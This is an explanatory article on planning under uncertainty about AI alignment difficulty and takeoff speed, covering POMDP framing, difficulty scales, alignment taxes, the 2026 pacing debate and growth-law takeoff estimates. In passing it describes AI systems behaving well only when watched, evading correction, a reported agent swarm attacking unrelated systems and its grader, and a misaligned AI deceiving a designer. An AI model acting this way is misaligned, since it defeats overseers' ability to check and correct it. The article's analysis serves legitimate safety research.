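# Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed as hidden parameters, and how to plan under uncertainty about them

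## Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed as hidden parameters: the basic idea

Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed are two unknown quantities in forecasts of how the development of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will go. AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment difficulty is how much safety work, and of what kind, developers must do before they can build AI of a stated capability without losing control of it. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. Takeoff speed is how quickly, in calendar time, AI gets from one stated milestone to another within that period. Nobody can yet measure either quantity, but both affect what developers and governments should do now. One way to plan is to treat them as hidden parameters,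 which are quantities that planners can't observe directly but can estimate with probabilities that they revise as evidence comes in.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses a chess analogy to explain why alignment might be hard. People checking the work of AI systems more capable than themselves would be like novices trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The paper places the difficulty of alignment "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible" and divides that spectrum into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large, focused research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they must not build one. Sammy Martin's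 *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* later offered a finer scale. It is part of *The AI Alignment and Deployment Problems*, a sequence of posts that aims to quantify the uncertainty about difficulty and reason about its effect on near-term strategy.

Takeoff is possible because AI can do AI research. A stronger model speeds up the research that produces its successor, and whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics preprint, takes its milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The period starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's best guess is that this takes 1.5 years if nobody slows down, though no one has yet seen it happen.

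### Two worlds that start alike

In one possible world, alignment is easy and takeoff is slow. A company trains a model that can do most of the work of its own research staff. In testing, the model occasionally cheats on a task or flatters a user. Engineers find the fault and train it away, and the fix still works in the next, stronger model. Research speeds up, but experiments are limited by computing power and chip factories take years to build, so it takes ten years for AI systems to far exceed human experts. Legislators have time to pass a law on AI, find that it works badly, and amend it. Delaying AI by a year in this world would postpone new medicines by a year and add little safety.

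A world where alignment is hard and takeoff is fast may begin with the same model, the same small faults and the same apparent repairs. But in this world the repairs teach the model to behave well only when it can tell that people are checking. Each generation of models designs the next within weeks. Eight months after AI research is automated, AI systems far exceed human experts, and their developers discover that the systems have goals other than the intended ones only when they can no longer switch them off. An extra year before research was automated might have helped a great deal if someone had known how to use it.

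There are also two mixed cases. If alignment is easy and takeoff is fast, AI would disrupt jobs and politics within months, but people would stay in control of the machines. If alignment is hard but takeoff is slow, researchers would have years to work on a problem that needs that long. Early observations may look much the same in all four combinations of difficulty and speed, which makes planning hard.

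### Parameters, states and signals

A parameter is a quantity that stays fixed while a process runs, unlike the state, which changes. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of an agent swinging an unfamiliar bat. The bat's position is part of the state. Its length is a parameter because it stays the same throughout the swing, and it is hidden if the agent can only infer it from how the bat moves. In planning for advanced AI, the state includes the capability of the best existing model, the safety research done so far and the date. Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed are the parameters. The remaining safety work is also part of the state because it shrinks as people do it, but the simplest version of the idea assumes that the total work required stays fixed.

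A signal is an observation whose probability depends on the hidden parameter. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses a puzzle to show how to learn from one. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It earns 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. The agent can give up 1 point to listen first, and it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the wrong door with probability 0.15.

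Before listening, the agent gives each door a probability of 0.5. This is the prior. Suppose it then hears the tiger on the left. The likelihood is the probability of that observation under each possible truth: 0.85 if the tiger is on the left, 0.15 if it is on the right. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one, which gives the posterior:

P(left | heard left) = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

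The agent uses this posterior as its prior for the next signal. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the probability rises to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the two signals cancel and the probability falls back to 0.5.

The agent then uses the posterior to decide whether to open a door or keep listening. After one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than losing 1 point to listen again. After two such sounds, the expected payoff is about +6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent starting in complete uncertainty does best in the long run if it listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. When they lowered the reliability of hearing from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose to five.

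If reliability fell to 0.5, a sound from the left would be equally probable wherever the tiger was, and the agent would stay at its prior however long it listened. Anthropic raised a similar worry about alignment, warning that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A clean test result provides no evidence about difficulty if it is equally probable in hard and easy worlds.

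### The decision problem

Let *d* be alignment difficulty and *v* be takeoff speed. The planner, who may be a developer or a government, starts with a prior *p*(*d*, *v*), which gives a probability to every pair of values. The prior is joint because the two quantities may be related, and separate priors would leave out that relationship. At each date *t* the planner takes an action *a*ₜ and then sees a signal *o*ₜ, whose probability depends on *d*, *v* and the actions taken so far. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, as in the tiger example.

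At the end comes a payoff *U*, which depends on the hidden pair, the actions and the signals. Signals enter the payoff because some of them, such as a serious accident, do damage as well as carry information. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps the signals seen so far to the next action. Its worth is the payoff it brings on average, over all the pairs the planner thinks possible:

*V*(π) = Σ *p*(*d*, *v*) × E[*U* | *d*, *v*, π]

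The sum runs over all pairs, and E is the expected payoff of following π if a given pair is the true one. A planner who judges policies by expected value picks the one with the highest *V*.

| Element | Tiger problem | Planning for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden parameter | Which door hides the tiger | Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed |
| Actions | Listen, open left, open right | Train a stronger model, delay, fund safety research, run tests |
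| Signals | A sound from the left or right | Test results, incidents, measured speed-up of AI research |
| Payoff | +10, −100, −1 | Benefits of AI, costs of delay, loss if control fails |
| Example of a policy | Listen until one side leads by two | Train the next model only after a stated set of tests comes back clean |

The comparison makes the AI problem look easier than it is. In the tiger puzzle, the payoffs and the reliability of hearing are given, whereas someone planning for AI has to estimate the payoffs and how reliable the evidence is. The puzzle also restarts after each opened door, with the tiger placed at random again, but a loss of control over AI might allow no second round.

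Problems of this kind are partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, a set of observations, and the probability of each observation given the action and the state it leads to. The agent cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief state (a probability for every possible state), which contains everything useful in the history of actions and observations. In the AI problem, the state has a visible part (capability, safety research done, date) and a hidden part, the pair (*d*, *v*), which no action changes. Actions in a POMDP generally both change the world and reveal something about it, so the framework has no separate category for actions that gather information. This suits the AI problem, where training a stronger model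 can add to the danger and also produce evidence about how large the danger is.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris introduced the narrower class, in which the hidden parameter is drawn from the prior at the start of each task and stays fixed until the task ends, so that "the hidden state has no dynamics". An agent that knew the value would face an ordinary decision process with nothing hidden. Both restrictions make inference simpler. Their agent also starts with a large amount of data from several related tasks, which gives it a fair idea of the parameter's likely values. We have no such data for takeoff. The prior over difficulty and speed has to come from theory, analogy and expert judgement, and competent people can start with very different priors. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a looser definition that lets the hidden parameter affect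 the rewards and change during an episode. This definition would suit a world in which a new training method makes alignment harder or easier halfway through.

### The call for pacing in 2026

The question became practical in September 2026, when Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Pacing, as he uses the term, does not mean halting model training. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek worldwide coordination. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needs pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

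Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind, one for each unknown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, which is evidence about takeoff speed. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them, which is evidence about alignment difficulty. The strength of that second piece of evidence is debatable, because it depends on how much more likely such an incident is if alignment is hard than if alignment is easy and a company ran a careless test.

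Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. The value of that time depends first on how much safety researchers can accomplish in it. Amodei thinks they can now accomplish a great deal, whereas slowing down in 2023, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown and points out that nobody has measured it in units of risk. In his scenario, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the hazard of a given model every 2.9 months. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Twelve months of such work would leave about one eighteenth of the original hazard. If safety research were half as productive, a little under a quarter would remain,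 and at a tenth of the productivity, about three quarters. The 2.9-month figure rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so these numbers illustrate how sensitive the result is to research productivity and are not a forecast.

Takeoff speed matters too, because a one-year delay lengthens an eighteen-month takeoff by two thirds but a ten-year takeoff by only a tenth. Speed also affects how much delay a given rule produces. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied with the AI Futures Project's projection that such a rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both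 figures are medians of wide distributions. A different view of takeoff would change them, because the rule slows only the part of progress that comes from AI doing the research.

Amodei's second essay also rejected the idea that AI development is a throw of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". A hidden-parameter model is compatible with his objection. Difficulty may be fixed, but the probability of disaster also depends on takeoff speed and the policy people follow, and a careful policy can lower it. Amodei and his critics disagree about how much. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz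 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if good operations and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. They also disagree about what China would do, but their disagreement about difficulty accounts for much of the gap between a modest slowdown and a pause.

Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI is impossible to build, it would stop. That is a policy in the sense defined above, since it ties an action to a belief. To follow it, Anthropic would need to know which observations are enough to change its belief, and how likely it is to make them while stopping is still possible.

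## How alignment difficulty is defined and measured

People who call alignment hard may mean that it needs techniques nobody has invented, that it needs a great deal of research, that aligned systems will cost much more than unaligned ones, or that safety work does little to reduce the danger. Each meaning calls for a different measure, and a problem can be hard by one measure and easy by another.

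In the *costly training* case, developers can align a very capable system with today's methods, but they need 20,000 people to rate the model's answers for three years. The extra training also uses as much computing power as building the model did. In the *unverifiable fix* case, two engineers spend a week on a small change to the training process, and the change gives the system the intended goals. But no existing test can distinguish a system with the fix from one that behaves well only while people are checking.

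### Anthropic's spectrum and Olah's chart

Anthropic's spectrum has no unit of difficulty, but is divided into three scenarios that differ in what would be enough to align very capable AI. At the easier end of the intermediate scenario, developers could make a lot of progress by refining Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model judges answers against written principles. At the harder end, the best hope would be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers by examining its internals.

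Costly training belongs in the optimistic scenario because existing techniques are enough, whatever they cost. The unverifiable fix is harder to classify. It also works, so the scenario is in fact optimistic, but Anthropic advises developers to assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. This fix comes with no such evidence, so a developer who followed the advice would have to act as if alignment might be impossible even after solving it.

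Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, published a chart in 2023 that shows alignment difficulty on a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs. NP as marks in between. (P vs. NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) Curves on the chart show how different groups spread their probability over this scale. Anthropic's curve peaks between the steam engine and Apollo and has a second peak near impossible.

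Olah presented the scale informally, and people have read it in two ways. One reading grades difficulty by the kind of problem developers face. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, reads it this way in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He argues that if developers face only problems they can detect and evaluate, they are in the trivial or steam engine range. By this test, costly training is a steam engine problem at any price, because developers can see each fault and whether they have removed it. The unverifiable fix falls outside that range, because nobody can detect whether the problem is still there. Hubinger thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo, since little evidence so far rules that out, and he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P vs. NP.

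### Research labour

The other reading of Olah's chart is about total effort. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post from early 2026, converts the marks into person-years, using rough estimates that its author obtained with the help of AI models:

| Project | Work counted | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | People who worked mainly on safety | 15,000 to 30,000 |
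| Apollo | All the rocketry that led up to it, and the programme itself | About 3.5 million |
| P vs. NP | Work so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| P vs. NP | Guess at the eventual total | 6,000 to 60,000 |

By these figures, P vs. NP needs about as much labour as steam engine safety and far less than Apollo, although it is further along the chart than both. The post concludes that, past Apollo, the chart measures how far a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which money and staff cannot reliably produce. The gap between the steam engine and Apollo is partly due to the steam engine figure covering only safety work, while the Apollo figure covers all of rocketry.

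To place alignment on this scale, the author compares fields at equal amounts of labour. AI safety has received somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years since 2001. Steam engine safety had received 3,600 by about 1870, when engineers already had safety valves and the first two laws of thermodynamics, and most of the remaining work was detailed engineering. Rocketry had received 27,000 by about 1954, when an American test missile could fly 200 miles and few people were talking about sending anyone into space. The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was after the same amount of labour, but more advanced than rocketry was, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent finished. Dividing the labour so far by that fraction gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The low estimate is within the range for steam engine safety, and the high estimate is less than a tenth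 of the labour for Apollo.

The fraction is the weak point because it depends on how difficult alignment is, which the calculation is supposed to measure. If alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough, much of the work so far may have contributed little, and the field could still be near the beginning after 10,000 person-years. Deciding which work to count raises a similar problem. Anthropic counts developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings, as safety research, but RLHF also makes models more useful and easier to sell. According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, the answer depends on how difficult alignment is, because if RLHF is not enough to align very capable systems, improving it may mostly advance their capabilities and hide their faults.

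Person-years will also become harder to interpret as AI systems take over research. The 2026 post raises the possibility that trustworthy AI systems will supply millions of person-years of alignment work within a few years, while people plan, supervise and check it. An Apollo-sized problem might then need far less human labour, much of it spent on verification.

The training needs 60,000 person-years of rating, twice the upper estimate for steam engine safety. If only researchers' time counts, it needs hardly any. The unverifiable fix took two person-weeks, so it is trivial by this measure unless the total includes the effort of finding out whether it works. Nobody knows how large that effort would be.

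### Martin's ten levels

Sammy Martin's scale measures difficulty with a list of techniques instead of a comparison with past projects. The difficulty level is the position of the first technique on the list that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, provided nobody trains the system towards harmful goals |
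| 2 | RLHF, carried out carefully across many situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, with AI feedback for cases that human raters miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI systems help to improve through research |
| 6 | Oversight that uses advanced interpretability to find and penalise deception inside the model |
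| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | Theory that predicts how a system will generalise, because experiments are too dangerous or come too late |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The scale's two main dividing lines are at levels 4 and 8. From level 4 up, a system can earn perfect ratings from people because it has learned what they want to see. From level 8 up, capable systems suddenly gain enough strategic awareness to evade every attempt to correct them, a change alignment researchers call a sharp left turn.

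The numbers only rank the levels. Martin suspects that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large, so going from 2 to 4 is not the same amount of progress as going from 6 to 8. He also ordered the techniques by power, so each is supposed to solve everything the previous one solves and more. A higher level does not always mean more work, because a more powerful technique might be easier to develop. For example, interpretability could turn out to need less work than scalable oversight.

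The required level may also rise as systems become more capable. Martin thought in 2023 that GPT-4 needed techniques at level 2 or 3 and that a slightly stronger model might need level 5. A statement about difficulty therefore has to specify how capable the system is. Martin considers two standards. Under the first, a technique has to work on systems of any intelligence. Under the second, it only has to work on systems capable enough to reduce the overall danger from AI, for example by doing alignment research themselves. The second standard is lower, but people who agree about how hard a given system is to align can still disagree about how capable a system has to be to reduce that danger.

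The 2024 revision, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, builds on the second standard. It introduces the concept of high-impact tasks, which would reduce the overall risk from AI, such as cheap and reliable defence against cyberattacks or the automation of research on oversight. Difficulty depends on the architecture of the AI system, the tasks it has to perform, and the amount and complexity of the feedback it needs before it performs them as intended. For a given architecture, set of tasks and training, the outcome is a matter of fact, even if nobody can work it out in advance. Alignment is hard if the feedback has to become much more complex each time the tasks become a little more demanding.

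Stephen McAleese suggested plotting the demands of the tasks and the complexity of the feedback on separate axes. The revision keeps them on one scale because people who think systems need very complex feedback also tend to think that only very powerful systems could make the world safe. This is a weak reason for merging them, since two quantities can be distinct even if people's opinions about them are correlated. Part of this correlation also comes from worries about what other developers will do with unaligned systems, which is a different problem from aligning one's own. A planner can keep the two quantities separate and still give them a correlated joint distribution.

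Costly training is at level 2 in both versions because the scale ignores price, but the unverifiable fix is placed differently. Martin's 2023 version defines difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to guide a system's behaviour well enough to mitigate the risks. Under that definition the fix belongs near the bottom, because it is an ordinary change to training that achieves this. The revision defines the problem as aligning powerful systems "such that we can be confident" that they will reduce risk. Nobody can be confident in the unverifiable fix, so the problem remains open until some technique can confirm that the fix worked, and the first technique on the list that examines the inside of a model is at level 6.

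The revision describes the effort needed for both verification and progress as rising steeply with the level. If that is right, cases like these two should be rare. But this assumption is built into the order of the list, and no one has observed a system at the higher levels on which to test it.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is what developers give up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. This can be money, but LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the tax is zero, developers lose nothing by aligning a system and have no reason to release an unaligned one. At the maximum, an aligned system would have no useful capability.

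*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines each tax in a different unit. The performance tax is the drop in capability compared with an unaligned system. The development tax is the money, labour and computing power that developers spend on alignment. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. A method can do well on one tax and badly on another. For example, AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates value learning, which trains an AI system to have human values, as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but slow to get working.

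A preprint by Young (2026), *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, gives the performance tax a mathematical form. Researchers often represent what goes on inside a language model as vectors, and find that some directions correspond to recognisable properties. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one such direction and that capabilities occupy a set of directions, or subspace. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto that subspace. If the safety direction has length one and makes an angle θ with the subspace, this is:

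tax rate = cos² θ

The rate is zero at a right angle, so developers can increase safety without disturbing capability. It is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 if the safety direction lies entirely within the subspace. Using the formula requires identifying the safety direction correctly, which is the hard part of the unverifiable fix.

The alignment tax can even be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes an older finding that alignment training reduced some capabilities in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but not in larger ones. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which discusses AI systems that follow the law, uses the term "alignment subsidy" for cases where alignment improves performance. Results like these concern existing methods that work on current models, and do not measure how much research it would take to find a method for much more capable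 systems. That research might be enormous even if applying the method did not reduce performance.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) connects the resources needed to find a solution with those needed to use it. It treats difficulty as a curve showing how much safety a technology needs at each level of capability. It distinguishes once-and-done problems, where people can stop investing in safety after they find a solution, from ongoing problems such as computer security, where each advance in the technology opens new ways to attack it and defenders have to keep up. Two curves can pass through the same point today and diverge later, so the difficulty of aligning current models is a poor guide to the difficulty of aligning their successors.

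Costly training is a much harder case than the unverifiable fix by this measure. Its performance tax may be zero, but it doubles the computing bill and delays release by three years. The unverifiable fix has almost no tax of any kind.

### Safety productivity in economic models

Economists who model AI risk usually need a rate, so that they can compare a month of safety research with a month of delay. In his preprint on risk ceilings, Gan treats safety research as building a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against every later model:

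hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × *e*^(−*S*)

Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves the hazard. Productivity is how fast *S* grows. In Gan's scenario, a company that uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety adds 0.086 to *S* each month. Each month's addition cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, so the hazard halves in about eight months. Raising the share to 100 percent makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns and lets half of the usual learning happen without dedicated computing power.

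The amount of work needed depends on how productive safety research is and how dangerous the models are to begin with. A company that has to cut the hazard to a sixteenth needs four halvings, which take about 32 months at the usual share. If the models were twice as dangerous, the company would need a fifth halving and about 40 months. If safety research were half as productive, the original four halvings would take about 64 months. People who call alignment hard often mean both that safety research is unproductive and that the models are dangerous to begin with. Gan separates the two. In his model, lower productivity means that research achieves less, but it does not change the danger of an unprotected model.

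Safety research may also speed up capability research, as RLHF did. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion preprint, includes cases in which a month of safety work removes some hazard but also makes more dangerous models arrive sooner.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to a maximum speed of one. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a constant rate, set between zero and one. Danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds this threshold. Harder alignment would mean that the threshold rises more slowly. If it rises at a rate of 0.25, a firm developing at full speed gains 0.75 on it in each unit of time. Waiting lets safety catch up, but spending more on safety has no effect, unlike in Gan's model.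 Planners would therefore want different definitions of difficulty depending on whether they think money can speed up alignment research or only time can help.

Productivity is low for costly training, where each unit of resources adds little protection, and very high for the unverifiable fix, where a week's work removes most of the hazard. However, Gan's formula concerns the true hazard. If a regulator relies on outside assessors to estimate that hazard, their estimate would not fall after the fix, because they could not verify it.

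### Where the measures disagree

| Measure | Unit | Costly training | Unverifiable fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spectrum | None | Optimistic | Optimistic in fact, possibly pessimistic for planning |
| Olah's chart as Hubinger reads it | Kind of problem | Steam engine | Harder than the steam engine |
| Research labour | Person-years | 60,000, if raters count | Almost none |
| Martin's scale, 2023 | Technique that works | Level 2 | Near the bottom |
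| Martin's scale, 2024 | Technique that works and earns confidence | Level 2 | Level 6 or above |
| Alignment tax | Performance, resources or calendar time | High | Near zero |
| Safety productivity | Hazard removed per month of research | Low, so hard | High, so easy |

Costly training is the harder case when difficulty is measured by labour, tax or productivity, while the unverifiable fix is harder on Hubinger's reading of the chart and on the 2024 scale. The ranking depends on whether a measure counts the work of finding a solution, applying it or checking it.

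A developer deciding whether to train a stronger model has to do all the safety work needed to keep control of it. If alignment difficulty covers all of that work, it should include checking whether a fix works, because a developer who cannot recognise a working fix cannot sensibly rely on it. A simple model can still represent difficulty with one number if the modeller states what the number includes. A forecast that alignment will require few resources and a forecast that it will be hard to verify can both be right, so it would be a mistake to average them as rival estimates of one quantity.

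### What difficulty leaves out

Alignment difficulty is distinct from the probability of catastrophe. Gan's companion preprint illustrates the difference with a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research early in the takeoff. The rule reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent in one case, and from 25 percent to 14 percent in another. It removes roughly half of the total hazard in both cases, so safety work is about equally effective in two worlds with very different chances of disaster. Haste could also cause a disaster even if alignment is easy. Anthropic blurs this distinction by describing its optimistic scenario as one where existing techniques are sufficient and the risk of catastrophic safety failures is very low.

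Alignment difficulty is also different from whether one particular system is aligned. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who consults an AI about which patients to treat without knowing whether its objective is to help or harm them. Suppose 40 percent of patients need a treatment, and the AI receives a new fact that separates them from the 60 percent who don't. A misaligned AI could report that two thirds of the larger group need the treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report matches the designer's records, and the designer treats the whole larger group instead of the smaller one.

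In their model, the designer's best response is to limit how many patients the AI's information can affect, which requires no knowledge of how hard alignment is in general. A company's care and luck also affect whether its system is aligned, so it could produce a misaligned system where alignment is easy or an aligned one where it is hard.

Whether developers will use a solution that exists is also a separate question, which *How difficult is AI Alignment?* calls the deployment problem. If a company knowingly gives its AI a crude goal such as raising sales because competitors are doing the same, that is not an alignment failure in the revision's sense, since the AI may be doing what the company intended. The alignment tax matters more here than the other measures of difficulty, because a company in a competitive market may be unable to bear a large one. The EA Forum's entry on the alignment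 tax describes one of Christiano's approaches as getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them to coordinate.

The costly training case would need that kind of help, since a company that spent three years on alignment could lose its market to one that did not. The unverifiable fix would spread easily because it is cheap, but so would an equally cheap fix that was useless, and developers could not tell which one they had adopted.

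## How takeoff speed is defined and estimated

Early writers on takeoff measured its speed in calendar time. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a fast takeoff as one lasting weeks or less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes both as standard statements of the idea. By either standard, the AI Futures Project's best guess of 1.5 years is not fast. Recent writers use broader definitions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for any acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

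### Calendar time, doubling time and returns to research

Planners need to know the calendar time between milestones, because legislation and safety research take months or years however fast AI improves. But that time depends on which milestones are used. Two forecasters who expect the same events will report different speeds if one measures from when AI automates software engineering and the other from when it automates all AI research. Forecasters can't measure the time until the last milestone has passed, so they estimate it from quantities they can observe earlier.

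One of these is the doubling time of some measure of capability. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, halving the computing power needed to train an equally capable system. How meaningful a doubling time is depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and it is unclear which scale is the natural one for intelligence.

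The third measure, returns to research (*r*), is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. It shows whether AI research done by AI would speed up or slow down, but it has no unit of time, so it doesn't show how long anything would take.

Bostrom's book already contained the idea behind *r*. He expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power (the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). A takeoff accelerates if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance. Bostrom had no data to compare the two, and current models are attempts to supply some.

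### The growth law

Most of these models start from a formula that economists use for innovation:

rate of software progress = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is software quality and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ describes the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the proportional improvement per month:

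growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β

Like Bostrom's fraction, this divides effort by resistance. When people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, resistance grows while effort does not, so progress slows.

Full automation changes the top of the fraction. If a company makes its AI researchers twice as efficient, it can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Effort is then proportional to software quality, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*, and the formula becomes:

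growth rate = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, progress continues but slows down. If they are equal, software keeps doubling at the same pace. Since *r* is defined as λ/β, the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is *r* = 1.

Researchers can also use the formula to estimate *r* from historical data. During steady growth, *E*^λ / *A*^β stays constant, so software quality doubles *r* times for each doubling of research effort. Dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort therefore gives an estimate of *r*.

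The step from *A* to *E* is easier to justify for efficiency gains than for capability gains. A more efficient model allows more copies to run, but a more capable one may do work that no number of weaker copies could do. Chan and colleagues assume that capability gains also raise effective effort in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

### What the estimates imply

Chan and colleagues take their numbers from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress with research effort in three subfields of AI. The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses these averages to calculate *r* = 1.386.

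The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 76 percent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

If the calculation continues, software quality becomes infinite after 19 months. Chan and colleagues take the model to break down at that point, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

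The 17 months are close to the AI Futures Project's 18, but the two figures measure different things. Chan and colleagues measure from a later point, when AI has automated all AI research, to the point when software progress is ten times faster. By then software quality has risen about 360-fold, but we cannot tell from the growth law whether that is enough to overtake the best human experts. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for either figure.

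The uncertainty about *r* is large. For computer vision, one of the three subfields, the 90 percent credible interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094, according to a comparison of published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The table below shows what the two ends of this interval would imply if the first doubling took 4.5 months and β stayed at 1.01.

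| Value of *r* | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings (512-fold) | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 21 percent longer | 8.2 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 3.4 years | Never |
| 1.386 | 24 percent shorter | 17 months | 17 months |
| 2.094 | 54 percent shorter | 8.4 months | 7.6 months |

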